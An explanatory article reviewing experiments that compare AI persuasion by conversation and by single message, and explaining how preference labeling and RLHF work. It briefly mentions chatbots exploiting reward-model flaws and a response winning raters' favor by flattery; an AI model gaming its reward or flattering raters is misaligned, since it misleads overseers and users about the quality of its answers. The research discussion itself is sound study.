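# AI persuasion by conversation and by single message, and what each implies for people who rate one AI response

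## What does a persuasion experiment measure, and what does a preference rater do?

AI persuasion is the use of text from an AI system to change what people believe, how they feel about an issue or what they do. The text comes from large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage. Companies train these models further into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers test how persuasive the models are in survey experiments, often on political questions. In some experiments, participants read a static message, which they cannot reply to. In others, they have a conversation of several turns, where a turn is one message from the participant together with the AI's reply. Only the conversation has interactivity, meaning that later text depends on what the participant has said.

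Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, reviewed the experiments that directly compare AI persuasion by conversation and by single message, and found mixed results on whether conversation persuades better. Whether such experiments tell us anything about people who rate AI responses depends on what the experiments and the ratings each measure. Companies that build chatbots pay these workers, called raters, to read AI responses and pick the better one, and then train the chatbot on those choices. This work is called preference labeling, and the rater typically judges a response that is already finished.

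### A persuasion experiment, step by step

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a political issue. Participants answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their answer in a text box. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. Most participants chatted for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. In two of the three experiments, some instead read a 200-word message that a model had written for the same purpose. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone answered the same three questions again.

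Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance, and the role of chance shrinks as the groups grow. The control group supplies the baseline. Noels and colleagues describe a propaganda experiment in which 47% of people agreed with an article's thesis after reading it, but so did roughly 24% of people who had read nothing, so the article's estimated effect was about 23 percentage points.

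Control groups differ between experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Comparing against this "active control" also subtracts any effect of merely talking to an AI.

In an invented example, 3,000 people in three groups of 1,000 rate their agreement with the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the center at rush hour". Average agreement starts at 50 in all three groups. At the end, it is 51 in the control group, 58 among people who read a static message, and 61 among people who had a conversation.

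The persuasive effect is the average attitude of the persuaded group after treatment minus that of the control group. For the static message it is 58 − 51 = 7 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one point on the 0-100 scale. The readers' average rose by 8, but the control group's average also rose by 1 without any attempt to persuade them. An effect of 7 pp could come from every reader moving seven points, or from 35% of readers moving twenty points while the rest did not move, so it does not mean that 7% of people changed sides.

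The persuasive effect of the conversation is 10 pp. The added effect of conversation is that figure minus the static message's effect of 7 pp, which leaves 3 pp. The control group cancels out of this subtraction, since (61 − 51) − (58 − 51) = 61 − 58, so Hackenburg and colleagues could compare the two formats in 2025 without using the control group. The same result can look small when described as 3 points on a 100-point scale, or large when the conversation is described as 43% more persuasive than the message, because 3 is 43% of 7.

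Some studies use other scales, such as 1 to 7, where an effect of 7 pp would appear as 0.42 points because the scale spans only six points. To compare studies, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study that measured policy attitudes with three 0-100 sliders, the standard deviation was 25.7 before the conversation and 27.1 after it. Dividing 7 by 25.7 gives 0.27 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the message would be above about 61% of the control group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

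Effect sizes in standard deviations have the weakness of depending on who took part. In a sample where answers have a standard deviation of only 15 points, the same 7 pp shift is 0.47 standard deviations, even though people's answers moved no further.

These results all describe attitudes within minutes of the treatment. Both Hackenburg teams measured attitudes again, after one month in the 2025 study and after five to ten months in the 2026 study, and found that much of the effect had faded.

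### How a choice between two responses becomes training

Preference labeling starts with a prompt, the text that a user sends to a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers with just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response. The training data includes the prompt, the two responses and which one the rater preferred, but not why. The rater may have cared about accuracy, liked the caution, or found a full sentence more satisfying than a bare name.

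Developers collect such choices in large numbers. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta gathered over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chatbots by asking workers to write a prompt and then choose between two responses. The workers followed written criteria, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Other projects ask for scores or for rankings of several responses, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) documents.

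Even a million comparisons cover a tiny part of what a chatbot might write, so developers need a way to extend the verdicts to responses no rater has read. They train a reward model, which is a model that predicts which response raters would favor. (Its target can also be something other than raters' choices, a possibility that matters below.) Developers often build it from a language model by removing the part that produces words and putting in its place a part that produces a single number, the reward r. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

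P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise choices can therefore show whether raters prefer one response to another, but never whether a response is good in absolute terms.

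In the last step the developer trains the chatbot itself. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this training tends to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract from each score a penalty that grows as the chatbot's responses drift away from those of the model before this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

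This kind of labeling is still in use. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing and safety) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve the company's models. A chatbot can also learn from signals other than raters' choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

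Participants in a persuasion experiment state their position on an issue twice, and the researchers compare group averages. A preference rater chooses the better of two texts once. Most persuasion experiments give each participant a single treatment, which keeps people from comparing messages, whereas a rater's job is to compare them. Labeling also has no control group, and nobody asks raters for their own views before they start, so the labeling data would not show whether a response had moved a rater's opinion of congestion charges by seven points.

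### Three quantities that are easy to run together

Discussions of AI persuasion and training tend to confuse the effect of reading one message, the added effect of conversation and the effect on a rating. The experiment on congestion charges measured the first (7 pp) and the second (3 pp), but not the third. To measure the effect on a rating, researchers would need a different experiment. They could write a chatbot's advice on planning a trip downtown in two versions, identical except that one includes a paragraph in favor of the charge. One group of raters would compare the neutral version with a fixed rival response, and another group would compare the other version with the same rival. If 50% of raters choose the neutral version over the rival and 54% choose the version with the paragraph, the effect on the rating is 4 points of choice share, or a difference of about 0.16 in reward.

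Those 4 points are unrelated to the 0-100 attitude scale. They also would not prove that the raters were persuaded, since they may have found the extra paragraph interesting without coming to agree with it.

Researchers disagree about the size of the added effect of conversation, but we can't infer the rater's situation directly from that effect. Three invented outcomes show why. The first three columns of numbers are average attitudes at the end, and the last two are effects in percentage points.

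| Outcome | Control group | After one message | After a conversation | Effect of one message | Added effect of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation adds nothing | 51 | 58 | 58 | 7 | 0 |
| Both persuade, conversation more | 51 | 58 | 65 | 7 | 7 |
| Only conversation persuades | 51 | 51 | 58 | 0 | 7 |

Conversation adds 7 percentage points in two cases. When both formats persuade, a single message persuades its reader exactly as much as in the case where conversation adds nothing. When only conversation persuades, a single message has no effect. So we can learn little about how a single text affects its reader from the finding that conversation persuades more. The relevant measure for that reader is the effect of one message compared with a control group.

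The effect of one message on a rater's attitude doesn't determine how they rate it. Raters might come away slightly more favorable to congestion charges and still pick the other response because it answered the question better. If both responses make the same case, both could change the rater's attitude without affecting which one the rater prefers. A response can also win because it is clear and well argued, without changing the rater's opinion. Noels and colleagues warn about this last case, and treat questions such as which of two arguments is more convincing as proxies for persuasion, because people may call a message very persuasive and keep their own view.

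Ratings and attitudes are related, though. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude, after correcting for measurement error. That is a solid correlation by social science standards, but it leaves more than four fifths of the variation in attitudes unexplained (.41 squared is about .17). It may also overstate how well ratings identify the messages that persuade. People who already like a cause tend to rate every message for it highly and report favorable attitudes afterwards, which produces a positive correlation even if the highest-rated message changes the fewest minds.

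In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for both their attitude and ratings of their conversation partner, and some of the ratings did not track persuasion. Participants found an AI that had to write short, slow messages more human-like, though it persuaded them less. In the 2025 study, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a participant's belief would change, then used it to pick the most promising of 12 or more candidate replies at each turn. This method resembles RLHF, except that it optimized for belief change instead of a rater's approval.

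A preference rater reads a response and judges it without having a conversation. If a single message has almost no persuasive effect without conversation, the response is largely unable to shift the rater's opinions. If a single message can persuade, the rater may be influenced, and choices that reflect this influence may affect the reward model and, through it, the chatbot.

The reassuring conclusion, that a single response does little to change a rater's opinions, depends on how much one message persuades. Evidence that conversation persuades more, even much more, can't establish it. The conclusion also covers only changes of opinion, since a response can win a rater's favor by flattery without changing their political views. For the worrying conclusion, that persuasion affects ratings, single messages would have to persuade, reading a response to grade it would have to affect people much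 as reading an argument does, and a changed opinion would have to change which response they choose.

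## Which experiments found that one message persuaded as well as a conversation?

Five randomized studies from 2025 and 2026 compared a static message with an AI conversation and found no clear advantage for the conversation. They cover immigration, politics in the classroom, several Israeli policy disputes, cancer screening and a vaccine for teenagers. Three have a control group, so they also measure the effect of a single message on its own.

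The studies differ in who wrote the static text. In some, the same model wrote the message and held the conversation, so only the format changed. In others, participants read a government health text or a page from a medical journal, so the author differed as well as the format. The cancer screening trial has both kinds of text, and its result depends heavily on which one we compare with the chatbot.

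### One model in both formats

Theories of persuasion give two reasons to expect a conversation to persuade better than a single message. A persuader who knows something about the listener can choose arguments that suit that person. And according to the elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds more when they think an argument through, which having to reply should make them do. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both ideas with OpenAI's GPT-4. They ran the same experiment twice on American adults, once on immigration (1,862 people) and once on how far teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom (1,819 people). Participants answered three policy questions, and GPT-4 then tried to move them away from their position.

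The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups of roughly 310 people:

- One group read a generic message from GPT-4.
- Another read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader's age, religion, occupation, party and other survey answers.
- A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly.
- A fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, a style of counseling in which the counselor asks questions and reflects the answers back, so that people voice their own reasons for change. GPT-4 had instructions not to bring in any new arguments here.
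- Two control groups either chatted with GPT-4 about board games or read a message about them.

Argyle and colleagues found that the generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all moved attitudes by similar amounts. The effects of the successful treatments ranged from about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The interview often persuaded least, and its effect on immigration attitudes was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted that the generic message would persuade least, followed by the tailored message, the direct conversation and then the interview. The results were much the same when they asked participants whether they would vote for a candidate who held the view GPT-4 had argued for.

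In both kinds of conversation, GPT-4 also had the participant's survey answers. The direct conversation therefore had two advantages over the generic message: the model could reply, and it knew something about the participant. The researchers detected no added persuasion from the two together. They calculated that the study was large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 percentage points between formats.

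A comparison like this would be misleading if GPT-4 made better arguments in one format. To check, the researchers had a model summarize the core argument of every text in one sentence, then mapped the full texts and the summaries by similarity of meaning. The full texts clustered separately by format, but the summaries overlapped. So people in the different groups saw much the same arguments, presented in different ways.

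The format did affect how participants viewed people who disagreed with them. After the conversations about school teaching, participants were somewhat more willing to see such people as reasonable and worthy of respect, but the single messages didn't produce a significant change of this kind. Argyle and colleagues suspect that the topic explains the change, because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in those conversations. They also caution that participants spent a few minutes at most on any treatment, and that a longer conversation might do more.

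A health trial with much larger effects also found no difference between one message and a conversation. In *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) studied 915 American adults aged 45 to 75 who said they had never been screened for colorectal cancer or weren't sure. Before and after the treatment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have a colonoscopy in the next 12 months and how likely they were to do an at-home stool test.

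The control group of 247 people read a 642-word story about a cat and a dog in a storm. Another 232 people read a patient information page of the same length from *The Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA), written by human experts. GPT-4.1 wrote a persuasive pamphlet for each of 216 people, and the researchers asked it for 642 words. It held a conversation with each of the remaining 220, following a ten-step guide to motivational interviewing. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their treatment. In both AI groups, the model knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, health and most recent doctor's visit. It used these details freely. For example, a sample pamphlet for a conservative man of 48 has a section on self-reliance and conservative values.

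Compared with the story, the conversation raised the intention to do a stool test by 13.8 percentage points, the AI pamphlet by 12.9, and the JAMA page by 7.5. The conversation therefore raised it by 0.9 points more than the AI pamphlet, and for colonoscopy it raised intention slightly less than the pamphlet did.

Participants spent about six and a half minutes on the conversation, three minutes longer than readers spent on the pamphlet. The chatbot wrote 1,226 words on average, nearly twice the length of the pamphlet, while participants typed 88. Despite the extra text and the chance to ask questions, the conversation in this trial was less than one point more persuasive than the pamphlet.

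Sehgal and colleagues warn against concluding that the two formats are equal. Their data couldn't quite rule out a gap larger than 4.3 pp in stool-test intention, since an advantage of up to 4.8 pp for the chatbot remained plausible. They also doubt that their chatbot was a good motivational interviewer. It asked for concrete details in 80% of its turns and taught facts in 65%, but it brought out the person's values in only 4%. A better interviewer might have persuaded more people. But the interview that Argyle and colleagues designed followed the method much more closely, with no new arguments from the model, and it was their weakest treatment.

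An average gap near zero can also hide differences between groups. Among participants who had never discussed screening with a doctor, the chatbot raised stool-test intention by about 19 pp and the pamphlet by about 16 pp. Among the others, the chatbot raised it by only about 3 pp and the pamphlet by about 7 pp. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of many subgroups, so they are better treated as a hypothesis to test in another trial. One possible explanation is that people with unanswered questions gain most from being able to ask them.

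In both studies, the single AI message clearly persuaded people more than the control treatment did, so AI can persuade people on these topics without a conversation.

### Counting changed answers

Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, compared the formats in a looser and more natural setting, though their evidence is weaker. In Hebrew, 200 participants answered five disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether Israel should tax foods high in saturated fat, then discussed them or read about them, and answered again. One group of 50 chatted with another person on the messaging app Telegram, and a second chatted there with a GPT-4 bot. A third group read paragraphs by a person, and a fourth read paragraphs by GPT-4. The human paragraphs came from 50 other people, who each wrote three or four sentences on every question.

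The chats had no length limit, and either side could send several messages in a row. The bot had a made-up name, gender and occupation, and opinions the researchers drew at random. Another model rewrote each of its messages to match the participant's style. Participants knew in advance whether their partner was a person or a bot.

Participants who chatted with the bot changed 19.2% of their answers, and those who read its paragraphs changed 18.4%. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% for chats and 21.2% for paragraphs. Each group gave 250 answers (50 people times five questions), so the bot's two formats differed by two changed answers, 48 against 46. With 50 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

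These percentages can include changes of answer that persuasion didn't cause. Some people give a different answer the second time for no particular reason, and Havin and Kleinman had no control group that simply answered the questions twice. The bot's opinions were also random, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start, and a participant who then switched was moving away from the bot.

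The researchers found that participants tended to switch after disagreeing with their partner, most clearly in live chats and with bots. But people who already agreed with GPT-4's paragraphs didn't reliably keep their answer. Some of the 18.4% may therefore be noise, or movement away from the text. If so, the chat could have persuaded more people than the paragraphs did, even though the totals are nearly the same.

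The statistics contain a further trap. Havin and Kleinman report Bayes factors, which compare how probable the observed data are under two hypotheses. By convention, the label BF10 has this meaning:

BF10 = probability of the data if there is a difference / probability of the data if there is no difference

Havin and Kleinman report a BF10 of 13.41 for the bot's chats against its paragraphs, and they treat it as strong support for no difference between the formats. Under the usual notation, it would be strong evidence of a difference, because a BF10 of 13 means the data are 13 times more probable if the formats differ than if they don't. The reverse ratio, BF01, measures support for no difference.

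Their other results show which reading is right.

| Comparison | Answers changed | Gap | Value printed as BF10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot's chats and bot's paragraphs | 19.2% and 18.4% | 0.8 | 13.41 |
| Human chats and human paragraphs | 23.6% and 21.2% | 2.4 | 9.39 |
| Human paragraphs and bot's paragraphs | 21.2% and 18.4% | 2.8 | 7.69 |
| Human chats and bot's chats | 23.6% and 19.2% | 4.4 | 3.42 |

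The printed Bayes factor falls as the gap grows. Evidence for a difference would rise, so the printed numbers are almost certainly BF01 with the wrong label. If so, the researchers' interpretation holds and only the notation is wrong, but a reader who trusts the label would draw the opposite conclusion.

### When people wrote the text

In Sehgal and colleagues' cancer trial, the chatbot beat the JAMA page by 6.2 pp on stool tests, and GPT-4.1's pamphlet, which nobody could reply to, beat it by 5.3 pp. Nearly all of the chatbot's advantage therefore came from something that the two AI treatments shared, perhaps the tailoring or the openly persuasive tone, since the JAMA page was written to inform. A trial that compared an AI conversation only with a human-written text couldn't separate the effects of these features from the effect of conversation.

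A trial by an overlapping team has the same limitation but had the opposite result. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, randomized 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Each had a child of eligible age (roughly 11 to 17) who, as far as they knew, hadn't been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers. One group received no message. Another read their government's official health materials for at least three minutes. Two groups had a three-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination. The model used its default style with one group and gave shorter, more conversational replies to the other.

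The official materials immediately raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message, the default chatbot by 0.48, and the chatbot with short replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official materials still had an effect. No treatment increased the number of children vaccinated, according to parents' reports.

An earlier version of the report, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on 930 of the parents. The official materials were 589 to 680 words long, about the same as the 623 words the chatbots wrote on average. Parents had stated their intentions about two weeks before the treatment, which made it harder for them to remember their first answer and adjust the second to please the researchers.

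In this earlier analysis, the chatbot with short replies was 5.2 pp behind the official materials, while the gap between the default chatbot and the materials was small enough to be chance. The materials still had an effect of 7.4 pp after 45 days. Neither chatbot had a detectable effect at 15 days, although ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), a news summary of the published trial, reports that the chatbot with short replies was still ahead of no message then. In both accounts, that chatbot's effect had gone by day 45.

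Sehgal and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Xu and colleagues, in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate by about 4 percentage points more than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Parents had to spend only one minute on the brochure but spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot, so the comparison mixes the effect of conversation with the effect of paying attention for longer. When Sehgal and colleagues required at least three minutes for every treatment, the chatbot no longer had an advantage.

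In the vaccine trial, a good human-written text persuaded as well as a chatbot, and its effect lasted longer. No group read a message written by GPT-4o, so the trial didn't measure how much conversation adds when the author is the same.

### The same arguments as a text, a chat and a paid human

Another way to isolate the effect of format is to keep the arguments the same. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, did this in the second of two experiments, with Americans who had taken a side on whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, and every treatment aimed to move them closer to the middle from either side.

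Walter prepared a list of ten arguments, five in favor of immigration and five for reducing it, but doesn't say whether a person or a model wrote them. GPT-4o used the list in conversations with 287 participants. Another 283 talked to another participant who held the opposite view. These human persuaders could use the list, and they earned a one-dollar bonus if they succeeded. The remaining 277 participants read the list itself.

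Walter summarizes the reduction in polarization as roughly 10 percentage points for all three treatments, but this figure isn't comparable with the percentage points in the other studies. In the detailed results, people's distance from the middle of the seven-point scale shrank by 0.243 steps after reading the text, 0.144 after conversations with the AI and 0.095 after conversations with a person, though the last change could be due to chance. The scale has six steps from end to end, so the text moved its readers by about 4 pp and the AI moved people by about 2.4 pp. The figure of 10 seems to be a proportion of the starting distance. The human persuaders in the same experiment began 1.87 steps from the middle, and the three reductions are between 5% and 13% of that.

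The text produced the largest shift, but the differences between the three treatments were not significant when compared directly. When Walter adjusted for people's starting positions, their background and how much they said they had learned, participants in both kinds of conversation ended about 0.13 steps further from the middle than readers of the text, a borderline significant difference. So the results slightly favor the text and give no sign that conversation did better.

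This experiment had no control group, so some of the movement may have nothing to do with persuasion. Walter excluded everyone who began exactly in the middle. Some of the people who remained would normally have chosen the middle but happened to lean to one side that day, and they would move back when asked again. Even the human persuaders moved 0.12 steps toward the middle, nearly as much as the people who talked to the AI, although nobody was assigned to persuade them. But they had read the arguments and talked to someone from the other side, which could have persuaded them.

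Walter's first experiment, about American support for Ukraine, did include a control group, in which 9% of people moved toward the middle and 7% moved away from it. That suggests little drift, but the control chatbot had instructions to confirm people's views, which may have kept them from changing. Drift toward the middle makes the size of each effect uncertain, but it should largely cancel out when we compare the formats.

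The next table shows the added effect of conversation in the four studies whose results fit a 0-100 scale. Walter's row shows before-to-after changes, and the other rows compare each treatment with a control group. The vaccine row uses the earlier analysis of 930 parents.

| Study and outcome | Author of the static text | Static message (pp) | AI conversation (pp) | Added effect of conversation (pp) |
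|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argyle and colleagues, two policy issues | GPT-4 | about 2.5 to 4 | about 2.5 to 4 (direct argument) | none detected |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | GPT-4.1 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 0.9 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, stool test | human experts | 7.5 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, colonoscopy | GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 4.6 | −1.3 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, colonoscopy | human experts | 5.3 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
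| Walter, immigration | not stated | 4.1 | 2.4 | −1.7 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV vaccine | governments | 12.3 | 10.3 (default style) | −2.0 |
| Sehgal and colleagues, HPV vaccine | governments | 12.3 | 7.1 (short replies) | −5.2 |

The only large positive number comes from comparing an AI conversation with a human text on stool tests. The effect of a single message also varies far more between studies than the gap between formats does. A single text moved the average participant about 3 pp on immigration and about 13 pp on stool tests. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that AI persuades best on decisions that are unfamiliar and easy to act on. Many people know little about stool tests, so a few hundred words can tell them something new, but they may already have firm feelings about colonoscopies.

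### What participants thought of the conversations

People often liked the conversations better than the texts, even though the conversations were no more persuasive. In Walter's experiment, participants rated the AI conversation as more enjoyable than the human conversation or the text, and better at addressing their individual concerns. Neither of those ratings predicted how far participants moved toward the middle once Walter controlled for three factors that did: how much they had learned, how far they had reinterpreted what they already knew and how much they trusted the source. These are only correlations, because participants gave the ratings after the treatment, and someone who has just changed their mind may then rate the source as more trustworthy.

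The AI also made more arguments per conversation than people did, with a median of five compared with three. But in the AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with slightly less movement toward the middle. Walter takes this as a sign that the chatbot argued too much and added little that was new. The extra arguments could also be a result of resistance, because a chatbot will keep producing arguments when people disagree with it.

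In the health trials, higher ratings for empathy did not always come with higher ratings for effectiveness. In the cancer trial, the conversation scored 0.85 points higher than the JAMA page on a five-point empathy scale, and the AI pamphlet scored 0.55 points higher than the page. On a 20-point effectiveness scale, only the pamphlet scored significantly above the JAMA page. In the vaccine trial, parents rated the default chatbot as more empathetic than the official materials, but they rated both chatbots as less effective.

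People can find a chatbot warmer and more enjoyable than a plain text that persuades them just as well. Ratings of effectiveness were more accurate in the vaccine trial, where parents gave the higher score to the materials with the more lasting effect. They were less informative in the cancer trial, where the pamphlet scored higher than the conversation but the two changed people's intentions by almost the same amount.

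## Which experiments found that a conversation persuaded more?

In the largest comparison of the two formats, part of the British experiments that Hackenburg's team published in *Science* in December 2025, conversation persuaded more than a static message by a clear margin, as the researchers expected. Most of their work concerns what makes a chatbot persuasive in conversation, so they first checked that conversation was worth studying.

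### Two hundred words against nine minutes

The first of the three experiments compared a static message written by GPT-4o with conversations with GPT-4o, and the third made the same comparison with GPT-4.5. Participants who chatted could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but their conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation moved attitudes 2.94 percentage points further than a static message with GPT-4o, and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5. Gaps of that size would almost never arise by chance in samples this large. The researchers excluded conversations from the third experiment in which a reward model picked GPT-4.5's replies, because the static message had no such help.

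They describe the two gaps as conversation being 41% and 52% more persuasive. It is easy to conclude from this that a message has 41% less effect than a conversation, but the loss is smaller. The 41% is a share of the message's smaller effect, so we can work backward to both effects:

- Effect of GPT-4o's message: 2.94 / 0.41 ≈ 7.2 pp
- Effect of its conversation: 7.2 + 2.9 ≈ 10.1 pp
- Share of the effect that the message keeps: 7.2 / 10.1 = 1 / 1.41 ≈ 71%

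For GPT-4.5, the same steps give an effect of about 6.9 percentage points for the message and 10.5 for the conversation, so the message has about 66% (1 / 1.52) of the conversation's effect. The researchers separately report an effect of 10.51 points for conversations with GPT-4.5, which matches the 10.5.

A text that takes about a minute to read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. This result is the strongest evidence that conversation persuades more, and it is also strong evidence that a single message persuades.

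Only 1.7% to 3.5% of people dropped out after the researchers assigned them to a group, but the rate differed somewhat between groups. The results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, or around 4 pp if the starting effect was about 10 pp. The main report doesn't say how much of the static message's effect remained, so it doesn't show whether conversation was still more persuasive by then. If the message's effect faded at the same rate, the gap would have shrunk from 2.9 pp to a little over 1 pp. If the message kept 56% of its effect, the two would have been equally persuasive. That is possible, since the government texts in the HPV vaccine trial kept about 60% of their effect after 45 days.

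The conversations differed from the 200-word message in length as well as interactivity. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, AI replies averaged 294 words over a median of six turns, or roughly 1,760 words in total. People also spent much less time on the message than on a conversation, and the message had less room for facts, which the 2025 team links closely to persuasion. The 3-point gap could come from any of these differences, or from the AI's ability to respond to what people wrote. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed another group to read a static text as long as a conversation.

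### A fact sheet after two shootings

In two American experiments, static text persuaded people much less than conversation did. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of conspiracy theories that were only days old. They ran the first experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, and the second 6 to 8 days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

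Participants explained in their own words what they thought might be behind the event. A language model condensed each answer into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers analyzed only participants whose answers showed at least some suspicion of a conspiracy, 472 in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second.

They assigned half of the participants to a conversation of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to persuade them to give up the theory. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 pieces of information and links to news sources. The last quarter, the control group, debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

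Costello and colleagues report how much more the conversation persuaded people than the fact sheet did, and how much it persuaded them compared with the control group. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the fact sheet's effect. All figures in the table are points on a 0-100 scale, compared with the control group.

| Outcome | Trump: conversation | Trump: fact sheet | Kirk: conversation | Kirk: fact sheet |
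|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief in the participant's own theory | 7.0 | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| Fall in belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Fall in belief in hidden factors | 7.6 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Rise in trust in the official explanation | 2.4 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

On the participants' own theories, the fact sheet had 19% of the conversation's effect in the Trump experiment and 13% in the Kirk experiment. In the British experiments, the messages had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. The Trump and Kirk results are close to what we would expect if only conversation persuaded. The conversation's lead over the fact sheet was 5.6 points in the Trump experiment, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 9.7, and 6.5 points in the Kirk experiment, with a range of 3.4 to 9.5.

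The last row differs, however. In the Trump experiment, the fact sheet raised trust in the official explanation about as much as the conversation did, and in the Kirk experiment the gap between them was small enough to be due to chance. Costello and colleagues point out that there was hardly an official explanation of the Trump shooting to trust at the time.

The first preprint of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covered only the Trump experiment, and its abstract gives a single effect of 0.38 standard deviations for the conversation. The 2026 version shows that this is the difference between the conversation and the chat about pets. The difference between the conversation and the fact sheet was slightly smaller, at 0.32. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation beat the fact sheet by 0.35.

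Costello and colleagues print the fact sheets and Gemini's instructions in full, and in the Trump experiment the two matched poorly. The sheet, about 470 words long, describes the shooting, the gunman, the investigation and the political reaction, but doesn't rebut any particular theory. Gemini's instructions contain much of the same information plus a list of claims that investigators or reporters had already refuted, for example that the shooting was staged. Someone who believed it was staged could get an answer from Gemini but not from the sheet. One item on the sheet, that the gunman carried a remote transmitter, might even have increased a suspicious reader's doubts.

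The facts matched much better in the Kirk experiment. The sheet was about 450 words long, and nearly every sentence also appears in Gemini's instructions. But Gemini also had instructions to make the strongest case it could, and permission to verify facts on the web. The sheet opens with a request that readers separate speculation from fact, then reports events without arguing for any conclusion.

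So the fact sheet lacked an argument as well as interactivity, like the JAMA page in the cancer screening trial. Neither experiment had a group that read a persuasive text by Gemini, though such a text could have included much of what the chatbot said. The researchers classified Gemini's sentences by strategy and found that it relied less on facts in the Trump conversations than chatbots had in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how little anyone knew yet and pointed people to credible sources, and a static text can do both. Gemini also asked more questions to make people reflect, which is harder to do in a text that can't respond to the answers.

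The conversations also took longer, averaging 6.9 minutes, while 450 words take about two minutes to read at an ordinary pace.

Uneven dropout makes the evidence from the first experiment weaker than that from the second. After the Trump shooting, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, three quit during the chat about pets and nobody quit while reading the fact sheet. If the people who quit were the ones the chatbot annoyed, counting only those who stayed would make it look too persuasive. Costello and colleagues therefore counted everyone who quit as unchanged. They also ran a harsher check that drops the most extreme results from the groups with fewer dropouts, to show how small the effect could be in the worst case. Under that check, and allowing for the uncertainty of a small sample, the conversation's lead over the fact sheet in the Trump experiment could have been zero. In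 the Kirk experiment, the lead on all three conspiracy measures remained under the same check, even though the researchers kept all 34 conversations in which Gemini wrongly stated that Kirk had not been murdered.

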